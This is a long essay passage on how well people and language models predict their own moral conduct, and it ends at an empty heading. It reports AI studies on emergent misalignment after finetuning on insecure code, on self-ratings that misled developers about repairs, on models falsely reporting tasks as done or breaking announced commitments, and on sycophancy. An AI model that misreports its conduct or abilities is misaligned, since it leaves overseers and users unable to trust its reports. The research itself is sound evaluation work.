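|---|---|---|
| Give up a bus seat to an elderly person | 28.5% | 40.7% |
| Give money to the homeless | 16.2% | 22.0% |
| Average of five selfless acts | 28.3% | 36.1% |
| Copy a neighbor's answers in an exam | 24.6% | 25.2% |
| Average of five selfish acts | 23.1% | 25.6% |

The wording clearly changed forecasts for all five selfless acts but did not reliably change them for any of the selfish ones. Critcher and Dunning attribute this to people's beliefs about what influences behavior. In a separate survey, students thought that conscience does more than social pressure to make people act selflessly, but that the two are equally effective at stopping selfish acts. Picturing an individual brings conscience to mind, so it mainly raises forecasts of selfless acts.

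The wording of the question can change the size of a self-other gap. Suppose students put their own chance of giving up a bus seat at 60% (an invented figure). The gap is 31.5 points if the researcher asks about students in general and 19.3 if she asks about one random student, so the change in wording alone removes more than a third of the gap. Now suppose they put their own chance of copying in an exam at 5%. The gap is about −20 points with either wording. A researcher who asks about kindness with one wording and about cheating with the other could easily mistake the effect of the wording for a difference between the acts.

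The gap between students' forecasts for an individual and for the crowd also appeared mainly when the selfless acts had some moral weight. For acts such as offering a seat to a healthy 14-year-old or returning a dropped pack of cigarettes, their average forecast was 32.7% for the crowd and 35.6% for an individual. For weightier acts, such as offering a seat to an elderly passenger or returning a dropped $5 bill, the averages were 40.0% and 49.7%. The difference between the two gaps fell just short of statistical significance.

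The effect can also appear for selfish acts when people are anonymous. Another group of students predicted how players would act in a game where one player gets $10 and may give a partner as little as a penny. If the players would learn each other's identity, the students expected about as much selfishness from an individual player as from players in general. Anonymity made them expect more selfishness from players in general but hardly changed their forecast for an individual. Many experiments on cheating promise anonymity, so asking how "people" will act in them may be especially likely to produce a pessimistic answer.

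The better-than-average effect is also sensitive to wording. Critcher and Dunning cite earlier research in which people claimed much less superiority over a single person than over people in general. These studies did not measure what anyone did, so they cannot establish which wording is more accurate. Asking about an individual can improve a forecast of good deeds only if the forecast was too low to begin with.

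### When forecasts about others are too dark

Wording is unlikely to be the main reason peer forecasts are fairly accurate in some studies and too pessimistic in others. The students in the daffodil study and the managers both judged a crowd, but the students were too optimistic and the managers too pessimistic. The managers were also off by 25 points, while changing the wording moved the average forecast for selfless acts by about 8 points and hardly moved the forecasts for selfish ones.

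Whose behavior people are predicting may matter more. The Cornell students made predictions about fellow students, and in the voting study they had a few facts to go on. In Heath's experiment, forecasts were reasonable for classmates but worse than useless for service representatives. Familiarity doesn't fully explain this, though, because Heath also found the bias in a workplace where people had a lot of experience with those whose motives they were predicting.

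A forecast can also seem too cynical because the experiment samples different people from those the forecaster has met. In three experiments with 2,124 participants, *Selection effects on dishonest behavior* compared people who chose a task that let them lie for money with people randomly assigned to it. Those who chose it reported more correct predictions, which suggests that they lied more. When the researchers charged a fee to enter, fewer people were interested but the cheating became more intense. A manager who has mostly seen dishonesty among people who sought the opportunity may judge those people accurately but overestimate dishonesty in a random sample.

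The clearest evidence concerns temptation, because the wallet experiment varied the money and kept nearly everything else the same. As the sum rose, the public's forecasts of how many employees would contact the owner went from much too high to much too low. This suggests that people underestimate inertia and overestimate greed. An employee gains almost nothing by ignoring a wallet with no money in it, but writing to the owner is a nuisance. People also gain almost nothing by walking past a daffodil stall or leaving puzzle pieces on the floor, but helping takes effort. Forecasts of others' good behavior were too high in all three cases. They were too low for the wallet with $94.15, and people expected too much lying for money in the die-rolling game.

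The Prisoner's Dilemma at Cornell does not fit so well. Players gained by betraying their partners, but students' forecasts for others were nearly right. Perhaps people underestimate, more specifically, others' reluctance to lie or to take what belongs to someone else. A player who betrays a partner in the Prisoner's Dilemma breaks no rule and takes nothing the partner entrusted to her. Critcher and Dunning cite research by Detlef Fetchenhauer and Dunning in which people underestimated how many players would prove trustworthy in an economic game. In the usual version of such a game, one player hands over money and the other can keep it all, which is closer to keeping a wallet. But this explanation comes from looking back over a handful of studies, and testing it would require a new experiment that varied the size of the gain and the ownership of the money separately.

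Requests seem to have an effect of their own. Critcher and Dunning also cite work by Francis Flynn and Vanessa Lake, who found that people underestimate how likely others are to help when asked. People overestimated how likely others were to help with the spilled puzzle, where nobody asked for help. If forecasters overlook how hard it is to refuse someone, they will be too pessimistic about responses to requests for help and too optimistic about responses to harmful requests. Consistent with this, people underestimate how likely others are to obey a harmful order.

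## The view that self-reports carry private knowledge

People can expect too much of themselves on average and still know things about themselves that nobody else does. The studies of daffodils, wallets and cheating measured how far average predictions were from average behavior, so someone who defends self-reports can accept all of their results and still argue that self-reports are useful for ranking who is more likely to act well.

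Epley and Dunning examined this defense in a second paper, *The Mixed Blessings of Self-Knowledge in Behavioral Prediction: Enhanced Discrimination but Exacerbated Bias* (2006). They found that self-knowledge helps people tell who will act (discrimination, or ordering accuracy) but makes them worse at estimating how many will (bias, or level error).

Part of this advantage is automatic, because an observer who knows nothing about the individuals can't rank them. A fairer test gives the observer some information about each individual.

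### What a peer can learn from five facts

Dunning describes such a test from one of the Cornell voting studies. Students' forecasts of their own voting correlated with what they did at r = 0.51. Forecasts by peers who had read five pieces of information about a student's view of the election were nearly as good, at r = 0.48.

The peers did not get this information by watching the students. In the voting study described earlier, the students themselves supplied the facts about their interest in the election. If the five facts here were of the same kind, the peers were using the students' private knowledge. The result would then support the idea that self-reports carry private knowledge, but it also suggests that the useful part can be stated in a few lines. A researcher who wants to know who will vote may do best to ask people how much they care about the election and let someone else make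 the forecast. Peers who forecast this way in the earlier study also had a much smaller level error than the students themselves.

The form of the question can also limit ordering accuracy. Suppose 90 of 100 students say they will vote and 61 do. Even if all ten who said no stay at home, the correlation between the yes-or-no answers and voting is only 0.42. The reported 0.51 must come from finer answers, such as probabilities, or from a different sample. A student who doubts she will vote can answer 70% instead of 95% if asked for a probability, but a yes-or-no question hides much of what people know about themselves when nearly everyone gives the flattering answer.

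Private information can also make a forecast worse. In three studies, Helzer and Dunning (2012) found that self-forecasts and peer forecasts correlated equally well with later results, such as exam scores, but that self-forecasts were more overoptimistic. Students gave too much weight to the score they were aiming for, which their peers did not know. The same participants rated past behavior as more informative when they were predicting another person, but thought their own aspirations more valuable when someone else was trying to predict them.

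College students' roommates predicted more accurately than their parents whether the students' relationships would last, and the students themselves were the least accurate. Tara MacDonald and Michael Ross found this in a study of 74 students, according to the American Psychological Association's *Psychologists Explore Why Relationships Last* (1997). They asked the students, roommates and parents how serious, satisfied and in love the couple were, and had them list the relationship's strengths and challenges. They then checked after six months, and again a year later, which couples were still together. The students should have known more about the relationship than anyone except their partner, but MacDonald and Ross thought they had focused too much on the positive side.

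Optimism could explain much of this result. If many couples split up, a roommate who is gloomy about every romance will be right more often than a student in love, without knowing anything about the couple. Dunning nevertheless cites MacDonald and Ross's 1999 version as an example of ordering accuracy. He adds that supervisors and peers predicted surgical residents' final exam results better than the residents did, and that peer ratings predicted early promotion in the Navy better than self-ratings did. The Navy finding is weaker than it looks, because promotion depends partly on the impression an officer makes on others, and peer ratings measure that impression.

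### Which traits people know best in themselves

In *Who Knows What About a Person?*, Vazire (2010) proposed that whether people or those around them judge a trait more accurately depends on how easily others can observe the trait and how *evaluative* it is, meaning how desirable or undesirable people find it. Vazire expected people to judge themselves more accurately than others do on traits that are hard to observe, such as anxiety. Others should be more accurate on highly evaluative traits, such as intelligence, because people have too much at stake to judge themselves neutrally.

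To test the rule, Vazire had 165 participants rate themselves, and collected ratings of each from four friends and up to four strangers. She also needed a measure of each trait that did not depend on anyone's opinion. *Others may know us better than we know ourselves, study finds*, a 2010 article from Washington University in St. Louis, describes some of the tasks she used for this. Participants took an IQ test and joined a group discussion without a leader, which showed who took charge. They also gave a two-minute speech about what they liked and disliked about their bodies to stern-looking experimenters. Coders watched the videos for signs of anxiety, such as nervous hand movements.

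Vazire reports the results in *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (2010), an essay for the National Humanities Center. Participants' own ratings were more accurate for anxiety and self-esteem, and friends' ratings were more accurate for intelligence and creativity. The two were equally accurate for assertiveness and talkativeness. Accuracy again means ranking people in the right order. Friends and family gave rosier ratings than the participants gave themselves, but on the evaluative traits, the people they rated highest did score highest. At Cornell, people's forecasts were rosier for themselves than for others, so the direction of the bias depends partly on whether the "others" are friends or fellow students in general.

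In an article for the Association for Psychological Science, Vazire advises trusting people about how happy or pessimistic they are, but trusting their friends about whether they are selfish or callous. None of the six traits in her laboratory test was a moral one, so this advice extends the rule to morality without a direct test. The extension is plausible because Tappin and McKay found that unjustified self-praise was greatest for moral traits.

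Self-reports look somewhat more accurate when compared with records of daily life. Vazire and Matthias Mehl had people wear a device for four days that recorded the sounds around them at intervals. People's own accounts of how they typically behaved were about as accurate overall as those of friends and family. The participants were better at judging how much they argued, but their friends and family were better at judging how often they went to class. Later research on abilities has also given mixed results. According to *Believing in one's abilities*, other people often judged verbal intelligence better, but people knew more about how well they themselves understood their own feelings and dealt with others. For creativity, both were often at least somewhat accurate, so the friends' advantage that Vazire found may not be general.

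A study from the Covid-19 pandemic comes closer to moral conduct. *When thinking you are better leads to feeling worse* compared how much more people expected to restrict their behavior than their peers with how much more they actually did, and found a rank correlation of 0.55 between the two differences. People who thought they were more careful than their peers generally were, though by less than they believed. However, research on private behavior in a pandemic usually relies on people's own reports, and someone who likes to think of herself as careful may overstate her caution in both her prediction and her report.

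Knowing one's own mind can also lead to mistakes about other people. Dunning cites research in which college students had reservations about heavy drinking but did not realize that others shared them, and so went along with the crowd. Each student was right about her own feelings but wrongly took her classmates' conduct as a sign that they felt differently.

### Training a model to predict its own answers

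For a language model, the closest thing to a well-informed roommate is a second model that has studied the first one's behavior. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, used this comparison to test for *introspection*, which they define as access to facts about oneself that cannot be derived from the training data. A model introspects on a fact if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model with the same training data does not. The experiment has four steps:

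1. The researchers give the first model ordinary prompts and record its answers. It might continue the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji" with "Togo".
2. They *finetune* the model, which means training it further on a chosen set of examples, to answer questions about its own answers. Here the question is what the second character of its response would be, and the correct reply is "o".
3. They finetune a second model on the same facts about the first.
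4. They ask both models about the first model's answers to new kinds of task, and check the forecasts against what it answers.

Other questions were about whether the answer would be an odd or even number, or whether it would favor making money. The researchers trained the models on six sets of tasks and tested them on six others, but the properties to predict stayed the same. The models had to make their predictions without first reasoning in writing.

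| Model whose answers are forecast | Its own accuracy before finetuning | Its own accuracy after finetuning | Accuracy of the other model after finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 26.4% | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 32.6% | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |

Before finetuning, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. Afterwards, each predicted its own answers better than the other model did. Llama outperformed GPT-4o at predicting Llama's answers even though GPT-4o was the more capable model, so capability alone does not explain the result. More training examples did not close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama leveled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples.

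Binder and colleagues also tested whether the models could predict how likely their answers were. Suppose a model asked to name an animal answers "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. A perfect forecast would give a 70% probability that the second character is "a". On a task of this kind, the average error of Llama's forecasts fell from 23.0 to 8.7 after it trained on its own answers. For forecasters trained on another model's answers, the error fell only to 21.3. GPT-4o and Llama had trained only on the most likely answers, so the probabilities must have come from something other than that training.

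In a further experiment, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behavior by finetuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without giving it new examples of forecasts. On prompts where its answers had changed, GPT-4o's forecasts matched its new answers 35.4% of the time and its old ones 21.7%. The gap was larger for questions about the ethical stance of an answer, where 76% of the forecasts matched the new behavior and 24% the old. A model that had only memorized facts about itself would have kept forecasting the old answers.

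These results are good evidence that a model can have information about itself that a well-trained observer misses. That information is limited, since after 30,000 training examples the models still got about half of the questions wrong, and most of the properties were trivial. GPT-3.5, a weaker model, outperformed its observers by less than one percentage point. Binder and colleagues suspect that it lacked the general ability to work out such answers internally. If so, the far more capable models of 2026 may do better than those in the experiment.

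When the answer was long, the models did no better than always guessing the most common outcome. They could not forecast the sentiment of a movie review they would write, the name of a story's main character or the length of their response. Training on self-forecasts also did not consistently improve their performance on other tests of self-knowledge, except on one task very similar to the training.

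### Models that report what training has changed

A model may also know about habits it learned in training. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Tell Me About Yourself*, finetuned models on examples of a behavior, such as writing insecure code or making high-risk decisions, without describing it. According to Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, the models could then describe the behavior without examples in the prompt.

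This self-report isn't introspection as Binder and colleagues define it, because anyone who read the training examples could work out the same thing. It is still useful to someone who has access only to the model. Even a reader of the training data would learn something new from the self-report if the training had effects that the examples did not suggest.

*Emergent misalignment* is such an effect, in which finetuning on a narrow set of bad examples can make a model harmful in unrelated ways. Vaugrante and colleagues produced it in three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, using either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 pieces of insecure code. They then tried to reverse it by finetuning the models again on correct answers or secure code.

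To measure harmfulness, the researchers gave the models 320 prompts that invited harmful responses, such as insults and illegal advice. They collected ten responses to each prompt, had GPT-4.1 score them and kept the worst score. They also had the models rate themselves as harmless or harmful in four ways, including choosing a word, giving a number and answering an unrelated question in one of two languages, depending on which trait they thought described them. These self-ratings are claims about the model's own character, not forecasts of a particular act. Both measures run from 0 to 1.

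| Training, average of three model sizes | Harmfulness of responses | Self-rated harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Then correct trivia answers | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Then secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

The original models averaged 0.07 for harmfulness and rated themselves close to zero on such traits. Across all 15 versions, self-ratings and harmfulness had a rank correlation of 0.79. Vaugrante and colleagues conclude that developers can usefully ask models about their own safety, alongside behavioral tests. They warn that a model capable of deception might misreport what it knows.

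The second row of the table shows that self-ratings can mislead without deception. Retraining on correct trivia nearly repaired the largest model, whose harmfulness fell from 0.80 to 0.18. The averages imply that the two smaller models' harmfulness fell only from about 0.67 to 0.56. The average self-rating for all three models fell from 0.62 to 0.14. The two scales measure different things, so the gap between them isn't a true level error. But the self-ratings clearly improved much more than the smaller models' conduct did, so a developer who relied on them would have thought the repair had worked.

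Models could also produce these self-ratings without self-knowledge. The trivia models had learned to give wrong answers. If a model would once have called itself "helpful", that habit would lead it to choose "unhelpful", which happens to be true. This explanation doesn't apply to the code models, but they often produced irrelevant output, such as coding instructions. In two of the four formats, the researchers scored ambiguous answers as 0.5, so a confused model could seem to admit to some harmfulness without describing itself.

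Vaugrante and colleagues acknowledge that models may just learn to describe themselves as misaligned along with everything else they learn. They think the return of the self-ratings toward normal after retraining suggests something more consistent. But a habit of giving wrong answers would also fade when the model trained on correct ones. It would have been useful to compare the model with a second one that had read a sample of its responses, as Binder and colleagues did. Without that comparison, the study shows that self-ratings contain information about conduct, but not that the information is private.

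### One answer and a general tendency

Knowing how one would answer a particular question is different from knowing how one tends to behave. Binder and colleagues suggest that their models succeeded by *self-simulation*, in which the network internally computes its response to the prompt and then identifies the response's second character or ethical stance. This would explain why the models failed on long answers, since a network can't compute a whole movie review in the single step before it starts to reply.

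A question about moral conduct usually gives a model much less to simulate. "How often would you drop a correct answer if the user objected?" covers thousands of possible conversations without specifying any. Binder and colleagues tested an easier version, in which a model predicted whether it would change a particular answer when the user asked, "Are you sure?" Llama was right about itself 74.5% of the time, well above the 50% expected from guessing. But GPT-4o, after training on Llama's behavior, was right about Llama 76.5% of the time, so Llama showed no advantage from private knowledge on this question.

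In principle, a researcher could estimate a model's tendency by asking it to predict its responses in a hundred specific conversations and averaging the forecasts. For short answers there is little reason to do this because, as Binder and colleagues point out, one could run the model on the same prompts. Forecasts save effort when a task is long or dangerous to run, but their models failed to predict long outputs.

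The models finetuned by Betley et al. and by Vaugrante et al. partly answer this objection, because they described general tendencies that no prompt had spelled out. But the correlation of 0.79 comes from ranking different versions of a model, and a developer often needs to rank situations for one version. Suppose version A gives in to users 10% of the time in math and 50% in philosophy, and version B 40% and 80%. If A forecasts 30% for both subjects and B forecasts 60% for both, the forecasts rank the versions correctly but do not show that either version gives in more often in philosophy. Blandfort and Pawar's test across nine evaluations, published in 2026, requires a model to predict such differences between situations.

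The self-descriptions also became less reliable when the questions were more specific. Vaugrante and colleagues gave the models a questionnaire on moral values such as loyalty and fairness, and separately asked them to describe their values. For the code models, the questionnaire answers and the self-descriptions sometimes moved in opposite directions. The researchers attribute this partly to ambiguous questionnaire items.

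People seem to have the opposite difficulty. Zell and colleagues cite a synthesis of 22 meta-analyses, which found that people's ratings of their abilities matched their performance better when the ratings were about a specific domain than when they were broad. But a student who is asked a specific question, such as whether she will buy a daffodil, can still answer based on her intentions.

Vaugrante and colleagues also measured something like intentions in their models. They asked, for example, whether a model would prefer to reduce harm as much as possible or accept harm when that served its goals. Across the 15 versions, these stated preferences had a rank correlation of 0.90 with harmfulness, compared with 0.79 for the self-ratings, although with so few versions the difference could be due to chance. The preferences were no better than the self-ratings at showing whether retraining had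 worked. After retraining on correct trivia, the models averaged only 0.09 for harmful intentions, but their responses still scored 0.43 for harmfulness.

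## The view that a first-person answer is a commitment and not a forecast

The accounts so far all treat "I would give" as a forecast, which is right or wrong depending on what the speaker later does. Several philosophers argue that a statement like "I will refuse" normally expresses a decision. Someone who says it and then gives in has failed to do what she decided, which is a different fault from misjudging the evidence.

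### Deciding and estimating

In *Intention*, Anscombe (1957) distinguished expressions of intention from estimates of the future by the kind of reason that would justify them. In *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, Speaks (2004) gives the example of a student who says "I am going to fail this exam." If you ask her why and she says she has failed all her other exams, she is giving evidence, so her statement was an estimate. If she says she wants to annoy her parents, she is giving a reason for failing, so her statement expressed an intention.

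Anscombe also compares a man's shopping list with a list made by a detective who follows him around the shop. If both lists include butter but the man buys margarine, his mistake is in what he bought, while the detective's is in what he wrote. A self-forecast that expresses a decision is like the shopper's list, so a level error shows that people failed to do what they had decided to do.

In *Precis of Authority and Estrangement*, a summary of his 2001 book, Moran (2004) makes a similar distinction between two kinds of question. A person answers a theoretical question about herself, such as "What was I about to do?", by discovering what is already the case. She answers a deliberative question, such as "What am I going to do now?", by making up her mind. Moran discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a gambler who has resolved to stop. The gambler has to be realistic about his history and also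 answerable for his resolution, but he can use either demand to evade the other, by treating a relapse as a mere probability or by ignoring his record because he has made a resolution.

In *Agency and Evidence*, Marušić and Schwenkler use an example from Marušić's 2015 book *Evidence and Agency*. A runner has an 80% chance of winning a marathon place in a lottery, and an 80% chance of running the marathon if she wins a place. A bookmaker would offer the same odds on both. But the runner can only wait for the lottery result, whereas she can decide whether to run.

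The argument also applies to a promise that someone has often broken. Suppose Anna has promised a friend ten times that she would be on time for dinner, and has been late seven times. The friend asks whether she will be on time on Friday.

1. Being on time is difficult for Anna, but it is up to her.
2. When an act is up to her, she settles whether she will do it by deciding whether to do it.
3. She decides by weighing reasons, such as the food getting cold. Her past lateness is no reason to be late again.
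4. "I'll be there at seven" therefore expresses her decision, and it doesn't need the evidence that an estimate would need.
5. If she said "There's a 30% chance", she would be treating her own choice like the weather, and her friend could complain that she hadn't promised anything.

The first step is plausible even if Anna is easily distracted. In the 3:16 AM interview *Evidence agency and bad faith*, Marušić argues that what we do is still up to us when we are tempted, because we give in to temptation freely.

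The fourth step is harder to accept, because Anna's record should affect what she does. It might lead her to set an alarm or order a taxi. Marušić and Schwenkler agree that she should consider how difficult the act is and prepare for it, but they do not think she should turn the difficulty into a prediction. Preparing is hard to separate from predicting, though, since the value of a taxi depends on how likely she is to be late without one. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) defends a middle position, in which people can sometimes use predictions of their own choices when deciding what to do. Marušić and Schwenkler also accept that a 20% chance of failure can prevent the runner from knowing that she will run. So anyone who only wants to know when Anna will arrive should look at her record.

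### Two questions behind one gap

A student who is asked whether she will buy a daffodil can decide on the spot. She can't decide for her classmates, so she has to estimate what they will do. If the Cornell students answered this way, they were answering two kinds of question, and the gap between their forecasts for themselves and for others need not come from a single bias such as vanity or cynicism.

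This view would also explain why people resist using base rates to predict their own behavior, which Epley and Dunning treated as a source of error. The share of a class that buys daffodils is evidence about whether a student will buy one, but it is hardly a reason for her to buy one or not. The view also fits Koehler and Poon's finding that people's predictions about themselves follow the strength of their intentions.

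The students' answers were still a poor guide to what they did at the sale. Even if every student who bought a daffodil had said she would, nearly half of those who said they would buy one did not. The failure is just as large if we call the answers commitments instead of forecasts.

The commitment view also cannot explain every self-forecast. In the Toronto cheating study, forecasters said they would cheat on about a third of the sums. They were probably estimating, since people are unlikely to have decided in advance to cheat that much and then told a researcher.

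### When researchers ask for a probability

Many researchers ask for a percentage, which seems to call for an estimate. The Ontario surveys asked for one, and people still overestimated their chances of finishing their projects. A defender of the commitment view could answer that people use the percentage to express how firmly they have decided. That is possible, but it makes the view difficult to test.

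*Accuracy, Error, and Bias in Predictions for Real Versus Hypothetical Events*, by Armor and Sackett, provides some evidence against this view. In three experiments, participants predicted how well they would perform on a task. Those who thought the task was hypothetical were too optimistic, often by a large margin, and their predictions did not correlate with their performance. Those who expected to do the task were less optimistic and very accurate. If commitment caused the optimism, it should have been stronger among people who expected to act. However, the experiments measured performance, which is only partly under a person's control, and students who predicted whether they would buy daffodils at a real sale were far too optimistic.

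Paying people for accuracy would make it clearer that the researcher wants a forecast. Heath and the wallet researchers paid for accuracy, but only in forecasts about others. Paying for accurate self-forecasts creates a new problem, because a student who predicted she would buy a daffodil can earn the money by buying one.

Some people may give the respectable answer instead of stating a decision or an honest estimate. *Social Influence by Requesting Self-Prophecy* (Spangenberg and Greenwald, 1999) describes a telephone study before a minor primary election in Washington State. Of the people who had seldom voted before, 75% predicted that they would vote, but few of them did. Spangenberg and Greenwald suspect that many knew they probably wouldn't vote and gave the respectable answer.

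### How a prediction changes later conduct

If people commit themselves by saying what they will do, the statement should make them more likely to do it. Steven Sherman found such an effect in three experiments in 1980. He asked some participants to predict whether they would agree to a request, and they later received the real request. Others received only the request. Spangenberg and Greenwald give the results:

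| Request | Participants | Agreed without predicting | Predicted they would agree | Agreed after predicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write an essay against their own opinion | 36 | 67% | 29% | 33% |
| Sing the US national anthem over the telephone | 52 | 68% | 44% | 42% |
| Collect money for the American Cancer Society for three hours | 91 | 4% | 48% | 31% |

The percentage of people who predicted they would agree to the charity request was 44 points higher than the percentage who agreed among those not asked to predict, but only 17 points higher than among those who had predicted. Sherman called such errors "self-erasing". Predicting made people more willing to collect money and less willing to sing. The groups were small, though, and the percentages do not show whether the people who agreed were the same ones who had said they would.

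A later experiment found a similar pattern for cheating. Spangenberg and Obermiller gave 81 college students a take-home quiz on which they could cheat. Among students who had not been asked to predict whether they would cheat, 29% resisted. Among those who had been asked, 59% predicted that they would resist and 51% did.

*Increasing Voting Behavior by Asking People if They Expect to Vote* (Greenwald, Carnot and colleagues, 1987) reports a test of the method on 60 students the evening before the 1984 US presidential election. Callers asked 32 of them whether they expected to vote and, when all 32 said yes, asked for their most important reason. Leaving out four students who claimed to have voted elsewhere, 87% of this group voted, compared with 62% of those who had made no prediction. Asking for a reason is close to Anscombe's "Why?" and may have turned some estimates into decisions, so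 the prediction alone may not have caused the difference. A later experiment with 1,139 Seattle voters found no effect, although turnout was already too high to rise much.

Asking people about their conduct can change it, and psychologists now call this the *question-behavior effect*. Later reviews found the effect to be much smaller than Sherman's results suggest. Wood, Conner and Miles (2016), in *The impact of asking intention or self-prediction questions on subsequent behaviour*, pooled 116 tests and found an average effect of 0.24 standard deviations. They found little support for the main explanations, including cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their conduct conflicts with their beliefs.

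In *Asking questions changes health-related behavior*, Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues (2020) found that asking people questions changed their health-related behavior by only 0.06 standard deviations across 43 randomized trials with more than 104,000 participants. They also found signs of publication bias, meaning that studies with positive results were more likely to be published. In the six preregistered trials, the effect was practically zero (−0.02).

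Merely asking people about their health behavior therefore does little to change it. The trials are weaker evidence about promises, because filling in a questionnaire is not like giving one's word to a friend. But they make it less likely that asking students to predict whether they would buy a daffodil greatly increased the number who did.

### What a model needs in order to commit itself

Anna can remember what she told her friend and leave home earlier because of it. McGeer argues that people have authority about their own minds because they can shape their own states in this way, not because their self-reports are accurate. A language model's "I will refuse" works as a commitment only if the statement likewise influences what the model does later.

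A first-person answer can work as a commitment within one conversation, because the model's earlier answers are part of the text it processes when it writes the next one. A model without memory has no access to that answer in a separate session, though "I would refuse" may still be accurate there if the same training shaped both the answer and the conduct. A developer who asks about conduct in other sessions is therefore getting a forecast, even if it sounds like a promise. The developer could finetune the model on records of its own behavior to improve the forecast, but Blandfort and Pawar found that this also changes the behavior.

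Models often make promises they cannot keep. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, give the example of a chatbot that says "I will remind you tomorrow" although it will not run again until the user writes. They tested models with 293 requests for reminders, callbacks and similar services. Four small open-weight models, given no tools and no information about how they ran, promised something impossible or falsely reported it as done in 45.9% of their responses. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model, did so in 4.4%. Telling the smaller models that they could not act between messages nearly halved their failures.

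### Do models keep to what they said?

In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models questionnaires about their attitudes and intentions toward a specific behavior, followed by a task that tested that behavior. They compared statements made in the same conversation as the task with statements made in a separate one. They did not tell the models to be consistent.

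In the same conversation, answers and conduct correlated at 0.67 for honesty about confidence, 0.47 for sycophancy and 0.22 for risk-taking in a card game. The average of 0.40 is close to the correlation of about 0.47 between people's intentions and behavior. For implicit bias, measured with a test of stereotyped associations, the correlation was −0.59, so stronger intentions to avoid bias went with more stereotyped answers. When the questionnaire and the task were in separate sessions, the link collapsed for sycophancy but persisted for honesty and implicit bias.

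Even the positive correlations don't establish that the models were keeping to their answers. The questionnaires described policies, such as avoiding losses, and Kocielnik and colleagues found that models tended to adopt a policy just from being asked to evaluate it. Being asked the question could therefore have changed the models' behavior even if their answers had no effect.

*Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) tested how an answer already in a conversation affects a model's next answer. The experiment inserted either "Yes" or "No" as the model's reply to one question, such as "Is chess a sport?", kept everything else identical, and then asked a related question. In all 22 open-weight models, the first answer affected the second, and suppressing a single pattern of internal activity removed at least 83% of the effect. An earlier answer can therefore influence a later one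 even when nobody asks for consistency. But the first answer did not always make the same answer more likely the second time, and the questions asked for opinions about things like chess, not decisions about how to act.

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in six economic games. Each model received an announcement of what it would do, saw what the other players had announced and then chose privately. On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios, and most did so without showing in their written reasoning that they were breaking a promise.

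That figure is hard to interpret as promise-breaking because the researchers assigned the announcements. Three of the games had two options and three had six. If every announcement came up equally often, a model that ignored the one it was assigned would depart from it 50% of the time in the two-option games and 83% of the time in the six-option games, or 67% on average. The announcements may therefore have had a little influence. Shi and colleagues think models would probably break their own promises too, but a model might be more likely to keep to a choice it had made itself.

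In every run in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), three models expressed a strong commitment to following the rules, but they then broke the rules under pressure in 2.9% to 6.2% of runs. The commitments were mostly accurate, but they couldn't be used to predict which runs would have violations. The violation rates also don't show whether the models followed the rules because of what they had said or would have done so anyway.

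To test whether a model's first-person answer acts as a commitment, a researcher could ask the model what it would do in a situation and, if it answers "I will refuse", run that situation with the answer kept, deleted or replaced by its opposite. If the model refused equally often in all three versions, its answer would be at most a forecast.

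## Obedience to authority: forecasts and acts in people and in models

People's predictions about others are most clearly wrong when the act is obeying a harmful order. The Cornell students were roughly right about their peers in several studies, and the public was too cynical about whether people would return wallets holding $94.15. With obedience, people are far too optimistic about everyone. They expect others to refuse early and themselves to refuse even earlier, but in the best-known experiment most people obeyed to the end.

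### Milgram's experiment

Stanley Milgram recruited 40 men aged 20 to 50 for what he told them was a study of memory and learning at Yale University. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) describes the procedure. In each session, the volunteer played the "teacher" alongside an experimenter and a "learner", who both worked for Milgram. The volunteer sat at a panel with 30 switches, which ran from 15 to 450 volts in steps of 15. Their labels ranged from "Slight" to "Danger: Severe", except for the last two switches, which were marked only "XXX".

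The learner sat in another room. Whenever he gave a wrong answer, the volunteer was supposed to give him a stronger shock. The shocks were fake. At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall and stopped answering. If the volunteer hesitated, the experimenter used set phrases such as "The experiment requires that you continue." The session ended when the volunteer refused for good or pressed the last switch.

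Milgram reported in 1963 that he had described his obedience experiment to 14 Yale seniors studying psychology. On average, they predicted that 1.2% of participants would continue to the highest shock. Of the 40 men in the experiment, 26 (65%) did, and nobody stopped before 300 volts. The seniors' forecast was about 64 percentage points too low, so they expected participants to behave better than they did.

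Milgram also asked psychiatrists, college students and middle-class adults for forecasts, and a psychology textbook from Macmillan reports that all three groups expected every participant to refuse at some point. W. W. Norton's *Obedience to Authority*, a chapter in another textbook, reports a slightly higher forecast from the psychiatrists, that fewer than 1% of participants would obey to the end. The study had only 40 men, so chance alone leaves a range of about 50% to 78% around the measured rate, but even 50% is far above every forecast.

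The forecasts would be less mistaken if Milgram's participants had seen through the deception, because the forecasters were imagining real shocks. But according to an article in Scientific American, the participants overwhelmingly said afterwards that they had believed the experiment was real, and those who obeyed and those who refused reported similar levels of belief. These reports are more credible because anyone who had pressed the last switch had a good reason to claim he had known it was fake.

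Obedience varies with the situation, so we can't predict from the 65% alone how many people will obey in a new one. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, pooled 21 versions of the experiment with 740 participants and found that 43.6% went to the maximum voltage. The rate depended on eight features of the situation, including how forcefully the experimenter gave orders, how far away he was, how close the participant was to the learner and whether other people pressed the participant to disobey. The seniors' 1.2% would have been much too low for the average version as well.

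### Obeying, refusing or reporting

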